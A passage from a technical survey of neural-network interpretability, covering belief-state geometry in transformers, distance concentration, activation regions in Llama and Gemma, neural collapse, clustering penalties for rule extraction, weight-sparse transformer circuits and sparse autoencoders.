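The matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their machines repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts with no information gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or the random digit, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. After a few more symbols the observer knows the position for certain, so only a few belief states ever occur. A clustering method could in principle find all of them.

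A second machine, Mess3, also has three hidden states, but its symbols never determine which state it is in. New strings keep producing new belief states, which form a fractal inside a triangle. The fractal consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, one for each possible last symbol. Splitting the fractal according to the last symbol gives three pieces, the last two symbols give nine, and the last three give 27. The fractal's structure provides no reason to choose one of these numbers over the others.

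Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on strings from Mess3 and used linear regression to look for the belief states in its 64-dimensional final residual stream. They found a plane in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input, so the regression had not simply forced the points into the expected shape.

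For another process, the theory predicts 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The transformer represented the differences between these states across its layers combined, but not in the last layer alone. Clustering only the last layer would therefore merge states that give different probabilities for later symbols. The models were small and trained on artificial data, and the researchers had to know the true belief states to find them in the activations.

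### Distances in many dimensions

People often blame unclear clusters on the number of dimensions. Take two random points in a cube with sides of length 1. In one dimension, the squared difference between their coordinates has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) uses the fact that both quantities simply add up when the dimensions are independent. In $d$ dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance divided by its mean is therefore

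$$\frac{\sqrt{7d/180}}{d/6} \approx \frac{1.18}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This relative spread is 59% in 4 dimensions, 12% in 100 and under 2% in 4,096, the width of the hidden vectors in some language models. When the spread is this small, nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes how this affects searches, where the nearest point is hardly closer than a typical one.

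Clusters can still be distinct in high dimensions. Suppose two clusters each uniformly fill a cube with sides of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. Points in the same cube have an average squared distance of about 683, with a standard deviation of about 13. Shifting one cube by 0.1 in every dimension adds 41 to the average squared distance between the clusters, or about three standard deviations. Shifting it by 1.0 in a single dimension adds only 1, which is much less than the standard deviation. Having many dimensions therefore makes clusters easier to tell apart by distance when they differ a little in all of them, but harder when they differ in only a few.

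*The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) similarly argues that the problem doesn't arise as long as the distribution of distances has several distinct peaks. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives an example in which the relative difference between the closest and farthest pairs tends to zero, yet a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very probably the true one.

Real activations also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many numbers it takes to locate a point among its neighbours. It is 1 for the character-count curve, even though the curve bends through six dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of about 19 to 22 in six models whose hidden vectors have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values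 of roughly 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The value changes between layers, and Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues found that it peaks in the early to middle ones (*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

For random points in a 20-dimensional cube, the relative spread is 26%, compared with 2% in 4,096 dimensions. This is only a rough guide because activations don't fill a cube evenly, but it helps explain why comparing distances is still useful. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) also says that low intrinsic dimension greatly reduces the problem in many practical data sets.

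However, low intrinsic dimension does not create boundaries between clusters. A smooth 20-dimensional cloud of activations has no such boundaries, and cutting it in half along each dimension gives more than a million pieces.

### Dividing a language model into thousands of regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 regions. They used a mixture of factor analysers, which describes the activations as a collection of overlapping Gaussian clouds. A point $\mathbf{x}$ in region $k$ has the form

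$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_k + W_k\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which its points mainly vary, $\mathbf{z}$ gives the position along those directions, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is noise. Unlike k-means, the method lets each region stretch in its own directions.

For two layers of each model, the researchers fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations. They chose the starting centres with k-means, then adjusted the centres, directions, noise and region weights by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

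A point can belong partly to several regions. Take two equally common one-dimensional regions with centres at 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 0.8 has a 60% probability of belonging to the first and a 40% probability of belonging to the second. The method gives both probabilities, whereas k-means would assign the point entirely to the first region.

Shafran and colleagues checked a language model's labels against people's, then had it label a sample of regions, using 25 typical contexts for each. Some regions were narrow, such as one for various uses of the word "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as films or emotions. Inside the film region, different directions separated fantasy, television series and detective stories. Almost every region received a label, which is good evidence that nearby activations tend to have related meanings.

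When the researchers asked for more regions, a larger share of them were narrow, and the variation inside regions more often reflected meaning than grammar or spelling. Gemma's regions increasingly followed single words, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions. None of the three region counts stands out as the true number of clusters.

Many concepts covered several neighbouring regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The researchers took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 and asked a language model which of each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. Distance between centres is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to which regions belong together.

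Some information depends on where an activation lies within a region rather than on which region it is in. In one test, researchers tried to find and change the part of Gemma's activations that records which answer a multiple-choice question points to. They succeeded 80% of the time using the regions' centres and internal directions together, but only 39% using the centres alone. For facts about places, such as a city's continent, the centres alone were enough. But a single region covering all the activations did as well on those facts as the full mixture, so this result is not evidence for separate clusters.

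Shafran and colleagues also compared the mixtures with existing sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from many directions shared across the whole space. The table lists each method's average squared error, where lower is better.

| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | 1,000 regions | 8,000 regions | 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
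| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

In the paper's figures, the mixtures are more accurate than the autoencoders at Llama's layer 8 and, with 32,000 regions, at Gemma's layer 18, although the text describes the autoencoders as more accurate in every setting. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture with the same number of regions, so activations within a region vary in structured ways that a cluster's average doesn't capture.

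The mixtures scored higher on interpretability. The researchers split each activation into the parts each method used, and measured what share of the parts' total length came from interpretable ones. This share averaged 96% for the mixtures and 29% for the autoencoders. The real gap is probably smaller, because the tests were different. A mixture uses only a centre and one offset, and people judged the offset by comparing the activation with its neighbours. An autoencoder uses many directions, and a language model judged whether an existing description of each one fitted the context.

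Finding meaningful regions does not show that there are gaps between them, because a mixture model would also divide a cloud with no gaps into regions with coherent themes if meaning changed smoothly across it. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, tested a related question on other language models. K-means clusters of the average vectors for different next tokens looked hundreds of times better separated than random groupings on some measures. But they were only 1.1 to 1.75 times better separated than clusters in a structureless Gaussian cloud with the same overall spread as the real vectors in every direction. This comparison may understate the true effect, because real categories help to create the spread that the artificial cloud copies.

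### When each class collapses to a point

Some networks do produce the clean clusters that rule extraction needs. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of image classifier on seven standard data sets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class drew together towards a single point, which they called neural collapse.

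The class averages also moved as far apart as possible. Measured from the overall average, they approached equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approached

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The average activations of three classes form an equilateral triangle, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair, and those of four classes form a regular tetrahedron. Each class's output weights came to point in the same direction as its average, and the network almost always chose the class with the nearest average. K-means with one cluster per class would easily separate the classes in such a layer.

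Neural collapse depends on demanding conditions, and Wu and Papyan (2024) list four in *Linguistic Collapse*: no more classes than the layer's dimensions plus one, equally many examples of each class, labels that do not conflict for similar inputs, and training that continues past zero error. The collapse also concerns the training images; *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that it did not occur on test images in a standard image classifier. The study also describes settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones.

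Perfect collapse is also less useful for interpretation than it seems. If every cat photograph maps to the same point, the layer has discarded differences in breed, pose and background. A rule that assigns that point to the class "cat" is correct, but it only repeats the network's output. To find which properties of the photograph led to that output, one has to look at earlier layers.

Collapse is only partial in the intermediate layers. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured it throughout three classifiers on five data sets. Variation within each class fell steadily over the first layers and then levelled off, while the angles between the class averages kept growing with depth. On simple tasks such as digit recognition, choosing the nearest class average matched the network's answer in fairly early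 layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this happened only in the final layers, and training did not noticeably reduce the variation within classes.

### Why language models do not collapse

Language models meet none of the four conditions if we treat each possible next token as a class. The text Wu and Papyan used has 29,233 different tokens, far more than the 1,024 dimensions of their widest model. Some tokens are far more common than others, and training normally ends after a few passes through the data. The same context can also have several correct continuations. "Once upon a time" begins over half the stories, but a comma follows it only about three quarters of the time.

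Wu and Papyan nevertheless found that measures of collapse improved with longer training and with larger models, up to 205 million weights. Their measure of variation within classes deserves some caution, because it divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class averages. Doubling the length of every vector would reduce the measure to a quarter of its size without changing the shape of the clusters. Abrahao found that a measure of this kind had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the 2026 paper.

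Abrahao instead divided the total variance into shares, which do not depend on the length of the vectors, in 14 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance in the second-to-last layer. Differences between ten broad categories of tokens accounted for 4% to 12%. The shares did not consistently rise or fall with model size. During training, the categories' share rose quickly, fell by more than half, and then partly recovered in four of six models, although the models kept getting better at prediction.

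Abrahao argues that the variation within a class is stored information about the context, not unfinished collapse. Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens in the same category. If all the contexts for that category had the same hidden vector, the model would give the two tokens the same probabilities every time. The average squared distance $D$ of the hidden vectors from their mean must therefore satisfy

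$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

where $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token, $I$ is the amount of information the context provides about the choice, and $R$ is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' output weight vectors. If the tokens are equally likely on average, with $I = 0.5$ and $R = 2$, then $D$ must be at least 0.5. The proof covers only categories of two tokens, and the minimum is low: in a test on 286 pairs, the spread in the direction that separates the two tokens was typically 21 times what the theory requires. But a model cannot reduce $D$ to zero and still let the context affect its choice, however long it trains.

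## Training networks to form separate clusters or sparser connections

Many hidden codes can produce the same outputs, and ordinary training does little to favour those that are easy to read. One remedy is to add a term to the error that favours readable codes. Huynh, working with James Reggia, changed the training this way but kept the usual steps for turning hidden activations into rules or state machines.

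### Pushing hidden vectors apart

Let $a_j^p$ be the activity of hidden unit $j$ on training example $p$. Huynh's network minimises

$$E = \alpha E_1 + \beta E_2, \qquad E_2 = -\tfrac12\sum_p\sum_q\sum_j \big(a_j^p - a_j^q\big)^2$$

where $E_1$ is the usual squared error at the outputs and the positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. $E_2$ adds up the squared distances between the hidden vectors of all pairs of examples. Because of the minus sign, reducing $E_2$ moves the vectors apart.

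With 4,000 examples there are 16 million pairs, but the gradient does not require comparing them. Take one example $p$ and hold the activities for all the others fixed. The differences for unit $j$ then add up to

$$\sum_q \big(a_j^p - a_j^q\big) = N\big(a_j^p - \bar a_j\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\bar a_j$ is the unit's average activity. Multiplying by the slope of the logistic function and by the input gives example $p$'s share of the gradient for an input weight:

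$$\frac{\partial E_2^p}{\partial w_{ji}} = -N\,\big(a_j^p-\bar a_j\big)\;a_j^p\big(1-a_j^p\big)\;x_i^p$$

The exact slope is twice as large because each pair appears twice in the sum, but this constant factor only changes the best value of $\beta$. Compared with ordinary backpropagation, each hidden unit has to store just one more number, its own average.

Suppose a unit's activities on four inputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.5. Gradient descent on $E_2$ pushes the first two down and the last two up until they are near 0 or 1, where the slope $a(1-a)$ is tiny. Huynh wanted this effect because a unit whose values gather near 0 and 1 needs only two intervals, "low" and "high".

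The formula can also be rewritten in terms of variance. For a single unit, the squared differences over all pairs add up to $2N^2$ times the variance of its activity, so

$$E_2 = -N^2\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(a_j)$$

The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most one quarter, which it reaches when half the values are 0 and half are 1. One weakness of $E_2$ is that it scores each unit separately, so two units that duplicate each other score as well as two that carry different information. $E_2$ alone also doesn't keep similar inputs together, and Huynh relied on $E_1$ for that.

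### Using the class labels

$E_2$ pushes apart even examples that belong to the same class. Huynh therefore tried two more selective terms. $E_3$ has the same formula as $E_2$ but includes only pairs from different classes. $E_4$ includes only pairs from the same class and has a plus sign, so reducing it pulls them together. If $N_C$ is the number of examples in the class of example $p$, and $\bar a_j^C$ is the unit's average activity over that class, the gradients are

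$$\frac{\partial E_3^p}{\partial w_{ji}} = -\Big[N\big(a_j^p-\bar a_j\big) - N_C\big(a_j^p-\bar a_j^C\big)\Big]a_j^p\big(1-a_j^p\big)x_i^p$$

$$\frac{\partial E_4^p}{\partial w_{ji}} = N_C\big(a_j^p-\bar a_j^C\big)\,a_j^p\big(1-a_j^p\big)x_i^p$$

Huynh's printed result for $E_3$ is missing the leading minus sign that the derivation requires. Each unit now stores an average for every class, and the network has to pass the class label back to the hidden layer.

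For instance, suppose two equally common classes have average activities of 0.8 and 0.2 on some unit, and one example from the first class has an activity of 0.3. The overall average is 0.5, so $E_2$ pushes this example further down, towards the wrong class, with a strength proportional to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If $E_3$ and $E_4$ have equal weight, their combined push is proportional to (0.3 − 0.5) − (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.3, which moves the example up towards its own class.

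### Fewer rules and smaller machines

Huynh tested the terms on five public data sets, with 100 runs on each. In each run, the networks with and without the terms started from the same random weights and used the same data split. The last column of the table shows the rules that C4.5rules learned directly from the data.

| Data set | Standard training | With $E_2$ | With $E_3$ and $E_4$ | C4.5rules |
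|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (noisy waves) | 70 rules, 85.1% | 14 rules, 85.2% | 9 rules, 85.7% | 78 rules, 77.3% |
| Yeast (protein location) | 90 rules, 51.6% | 51 rules, 51.4% | 53 rules, 51.8% | 37 rules, 59.2% |
| Image segmentation | 38 rules, 91.6% | 32 rules, 89.3% | 26 rules, 91.9% | 30 rules, 95.7% |
| Nursery (school applications) | 192 rules, 88.6% | 42 rules, 89.3% | 29 rules, 89.9% | 71 rules, 91.3% |
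| Splice (boundaries in DNA) | 90 rules, 90.2% | 79 rules, 89.9% | 27 rules, 90.9% | 40 rules, 94.3% |

The percentages are the rules' accuracy on test examples. $E_2$ reduced the number of rules on every data set, although the reduction on splice was not statistically significant. The class-aware terms did better on every data set except yeast, where they made no clear difference. Accuracy barely changed except on image segmentation, where it fell by about two points with $E_2$ and recovered with $E_3$ and $E_4$.

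The new terms seem to keep the whole rule set small, not just the rules from hidden units to classes. In one splice network, the hidden units came close to simply indicating a class, with rules such as "if unit 3 is high, the class is exon", so nearly all the complexity was in the rules from inputs to hidden units. The complete set, written in terms of the DNA letters, still had only 17 rules. One of them assigns a sequence to the exon class if positions 30, 31 and 34 are G, T and G. This rule reflects real biology, because introns, the stretches between exons, nearly always begin with GT.

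The waveform, yeast and image segmentation data sets have continuous inputs, and for these the number of rules understates how hard they are to read. Each condition is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the waveform networks kept an average of 54 input weights after pruning. Huynh therefore warns against comparing these rule counts directly with those of C4.5rules. The comparison is fair on the other two data sets, where the class-aware networks gave fewer but less accurate rules than C4.5rules. C4.5rules was more accurate on four of the five data sets, so someone who only wants rules about the data has little reason to train a network first.

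The number of rules also depends heavily on the rest of the procedure. Huynh's earlier conference paper, *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, reported an average of 567 rules for splice with standard training and 268 with $E_2$. The dissertation reported 90 with standard training, so changes unrelated to the new term removed more rules than the term did in either study. The earlier paper also left out image segmentation because accuracy fell as $\beta$ increased.

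Huynh used the same $E_2$ for recurrent networks, with one hidden vector for each time step. In one test, the network has to predict the next letter in a sequence made of the blocks "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in any order.

| Language | Hidden units | States with standard training | States with $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks "ba", "dii", "guuu" (smallest machine: 7) | 2 | 116 | 9.4 |
| Tomita 4 (smallest machine: 4) | 2 | 18 | 6.6 |
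| Small English-like grammar | 4 | 72 | 7.4 |
| Larger English-like grammar | 3 | 74 | 6.2 |

The results also varied less between runs. For the first language, the standard deviation fell from 92 states to 6. In the best runs, the procedure recovered the smallest machine for each of the first two languages.

Merging duplicate states at the end, which Huynh's procedure does not do, would probably have achieved part of this gain without any change to the training. The result for the larger grammar is also limited, because Huynh trained the networks on the whole grammar but extracted machines only from sentences of the form noun, verb, noun, "that", noun, verb. One of the resulting five-state machines predicts another noun where such a sentence should end.

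All these networks were tiny, though Huynh reports that trial runs of the recurrent ones with more hidden units gave similar results. The right value of $\beta$ differed between tasks, and Huynh had to find it by trial and error. If $\beta$ is too high, training pushes all the hidden vectors into the corners and the outputs become inaccurate. In most experiments, a few runs still produced very large rule sets or machines, and Huynh could not identify why.

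### Greater distances without clearer clusters

Huynh also tried $E_2$ on echo state networks, which have a large recurrent layer with fixed random connections. Training normally adjusts only the output weights, but Huynh used $E_2$, without the output error, to adjust the weights from the inputs to a recurrent layer of 100 units. For the larger English-like grammar, the average machine shrank from 192 states to 6.7, and the prediction error fell slightly. Shuffling the adjusted weights among the connections raised the average to 121 states, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their size.

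In these networks, three directions captured 99.9% of the variance in one typical hidden layer, compared with 30% in the same network without $E_2$. This fits the variance formula, because $E_2$ does not penalise duplicates and so can increase the total variance by making all 100 units rise and fall together. The clusters are clear partly because the layer varies almost entirely along these few directions.

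Distance can be a misleading measure of how well points cluster. Huynh gives the example of 16 points in an even grid. Stretching the grid improves $E_2$, but the points are still evenly spaced and no easier to group. Rescaling every unit to the same range removes this effect, but distance can still mislead. A variant called ESN+ sets the input weights from statistics on which words occur next to each other. Even after rescaling, it had larger average squared distances than the $E_2$ networks (27 compared with 22), but its machines averaged 132 states.

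### Making the states discrete during training

With $E_2$, hidden activities remain continuous, and the balance between the error terms limits how much they cluster. A stricter approach makes the hidden states discrete during training. Das and Mozer (1993) argued for this in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, because if a network learns without any grouping, nothing in training encourages its activities to fit the groups a researcher imposes later.

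Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, rounded each hidden unit to 0 or 1 at every step, which places the hidden vector at a corner of a cube. This prevents the drift they had seen on long strings. But the rounding function is flat except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They trained the network with a substitute slope, or pseudo-gradient, instead.

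Two hidden units rounded to on or off can represent only four states, so the seven-state language above needs at least three units. Huynh's $E_2$ networks learned it with two because some clusters lay between the four on-off combinations. Huynh also describes a stricter scheme in which exactly one hidden unit is on at a time and every weight is either $H$ or $-H$ for some fixed number $H$. This makes clustering trivial, but the network needs a hidden unit for every state.

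Das and Mozer's system, DOLCE, assumes that the task requires some finite set of states and finds them by clustering the hidden vectors during training, instead of fixing them in advance. It then moves each hidden vector towards the centre of its cluster before the next step. Huynh objects that the hidden activities then no longer come only from the network's weights and inputs. Any explanation of the network has to cover the clustering step as well, though pulling points towards known centres is easier to describe than a matrix of weights.

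*Interpretable neural networks with BP-SOM* (Weijters and van den Bosch, 1998) trained feedforward networks by combining backpropagation with a self-organising map, a grid of typical vectors that gradually adjust to resemble the data. The map learns from the hidden vectors and also guides their training. The resulting hidden layers were uniform and clustered, and earlier tests had found better performance on new examples with fewer hidden units. A map can hold several typical vectors for one class, so unlike $E_4$, it does not have to force very different members of the class together.

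Tamkin and colleagues' *Codebook Features* (2023) applies a similar idea to each hidden layer of a network, such as a transformer language model. It uses vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the most similar entry in a learned list, the codebook. With one entry per vector, this is clustering with a fixed number of clusters. The method can also combine the $k$ most similar entries or join the outputs of several codebooks, so that each combination of features no longer needs its own cluster. A codebook of 1,000 entries allows about $2\times10^{19}$ combinations of eight, but a reader has only 1,000 entries to interpret.

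### Setting most of the weights to zero

A network can also be easier to read if each unit has few connections. In the linear example that copies two inputs, weight decay penalizes the local code and the rotated one equally, but the local code needs only four nonzero weights while the rotated code needs eight.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied this principle to language models. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At most locations in the network, they also allowed only about one in four hidden activations to be nonzero. The sparse weights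 meant that each unit could read from and write to only a few channels (the coordinates of the residual stream), so spreading a concept over many channels used up scarce connections.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit and channel outside it was fixed at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

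The whole circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (units or channels) and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one unit detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it to the current position.
3. A positive copy favours a double closing mark, and a negative copy favours a single one.

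Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with all its units in place. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Successful predictions about new inputs like these are much better evidence for the proposed circuit than a plausible diagram.

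These examples show the method at its best, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit's components also have hundreds of connections to the rest of the model. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that had other uses too.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

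### Checking the small circuits

Measuring a circuit's size by its connections favours sparse models, because any part of a sparse model has fewer connections. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover some accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes then had about a third or a ninth as many weights. But they had slightly more nodes than the original model's circuits, which used 15% of all nodes on average. The remaining weights did form more separate groups, so this kind of separation does not guarantee that a model makes decisions in a simpler way.

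This result does not directly apply to Gao and colleagues' models, which were far sparser and were trained under the sparsity constraint from early on. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar language models on simple stories and counted the nodes in their circuits. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

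Drori then found that a small circuit can misrepresent the model it comes from. One test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because the first name is male. During the circuit search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by either matching the gender of the first name or choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it mostly matched the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 circuits met the target on the original sentences. Many of these gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, because they used a shortcut that the full model did not depend on.

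The search could even find a circuit for a task the model had never learned. When Drori set the task of predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, about 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronouns. In other circuits, a node's meaning changed when the rest of the model was removed.

Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. A search that rewards only small size and good performance may select nodes whose combined effect happens to be right. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues also found that removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. This shows that the nodes matter to the full model, but not that they do the same thing in it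 as in the isolated circuit. The successful predictions about brackets are stronger evidence, because they concern the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and tested single weights. For each one, they set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the description applied. If $L_0$ is the original model's average prediction error, $L_\varnothing$ the error without the weight, and $L_f$ the error with the weight restored only in the described places, the description's score for recovery is

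$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only at the positions a description covers lowers the error to 2.002. This recovers 80% of the effect. For a good description, restoring the weight at the covered positions must recover at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The description must also cover no more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions such as "always".

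| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart of Drori's model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover a sample of nonzero weights in the layers between attention steps. Sparse training clearly makes more individual weights describable, including about a quarter of those with the largest effects. But most nonzero weights still failed the test, and a passing description shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Weaker tests can mislead. In the dense models, about one weight in eight seemed to have a good description on the original text, but almost none of those descriptions held up reliably.

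### Using a readable network to explain an ordinary one

Huynh's rules describe the networks trained with the extra terms. A network trained in the usual way may classify just as accurately but group its inputs differently, as the two exclusive-or networks did. A lender that has not yet chosen a network can use the readable one and explain its decisions with that network's rules. Explaining a network already in use is harder, because a readable network with similar accuracy shows that a short description of the task exists, but not that the older network follows it.

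Gao and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one. Learned translations called bridges convert the hidden activations of each model into those of the other before every attention step and every layer of units. During training, they also switched from one model to the other partway through a calculation and penalised differences from the dense model's final output. The sparse model must therefore match the dense one at many intermediate points, a much stricter requirement than giving the same answers.

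They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. When they altered the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest the two models share some intermediate information. They don't establish that both models compute it the same way, because a bridge compares activations before and after a layer, not the steps in between. The tests also covered only two hand-picked channels and a four-layer dense model.

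The researchers also used the bracket circuit in a sparse model to predict failures on long nested lists, and dense models of similar ability failed on them too. The dense models may contain the same averaging circuit, but a different circuit could have the same weakness, because attention always takes a weighted average over earlier tokens.

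## Replacing clusters with sparse combinations of features

Huynh and others changed the training so that hidden vectors would fall into readable groups. One can also leave the network as it is and describe its hidden vectors with a sparse dictionary. The dictionary represents each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, whereas clustering assigns each vector to a single group.

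Suppose a layer with three units represents whether a text is in French, whether it asks a question and whether it concerns money, along these directions:

$$\mathbf{d}_F = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_Q = (-0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_M = (0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The eight combinations lie at the corners of a tilted cube, so a clustering method needs eight centres, while a dictionary needs three directions. A French text about money has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 1). Its dot products with the directions are 1, 0 and 1, which give the answer to each question separately. The dictionary can also record degrees. A text that is half in French has the vector (0.3, 0.4, 0), which is midway between two cluster centres, and the dictionary describes it as 0.5 times $\mathbf{d}_F$.

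### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

In a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance, and superposition may pack in more of them than there are units. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from a large sample of activation vectors. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder turns each vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of activities, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

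$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder weights and bias for entry $i$ of the dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the entry's direction, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector. Training leaves the network itself alone and minimises the average of

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$$

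The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so most entries are zero for any one input. Without the factor $\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$, training could shrink the penalty by making the activities tiny and the direction vectors long.

The penalty also makes active entries smaller than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. If a single entry with a direction of length 1 should have an activity of 1, the loss at activity $z$ is $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the activity is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active entries instead of penalizing their size. TopK, for example, keeps the $K$ largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero.

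### K-means as a special case

Now allow exactly one active entry and fix its activity at 1. The rebuilt vector is then just $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the error is the squared distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is what k-means minimises. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) describes k-means in this way, and Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, extended the comparison to sparse autoencoders. Even the encoder fits, because

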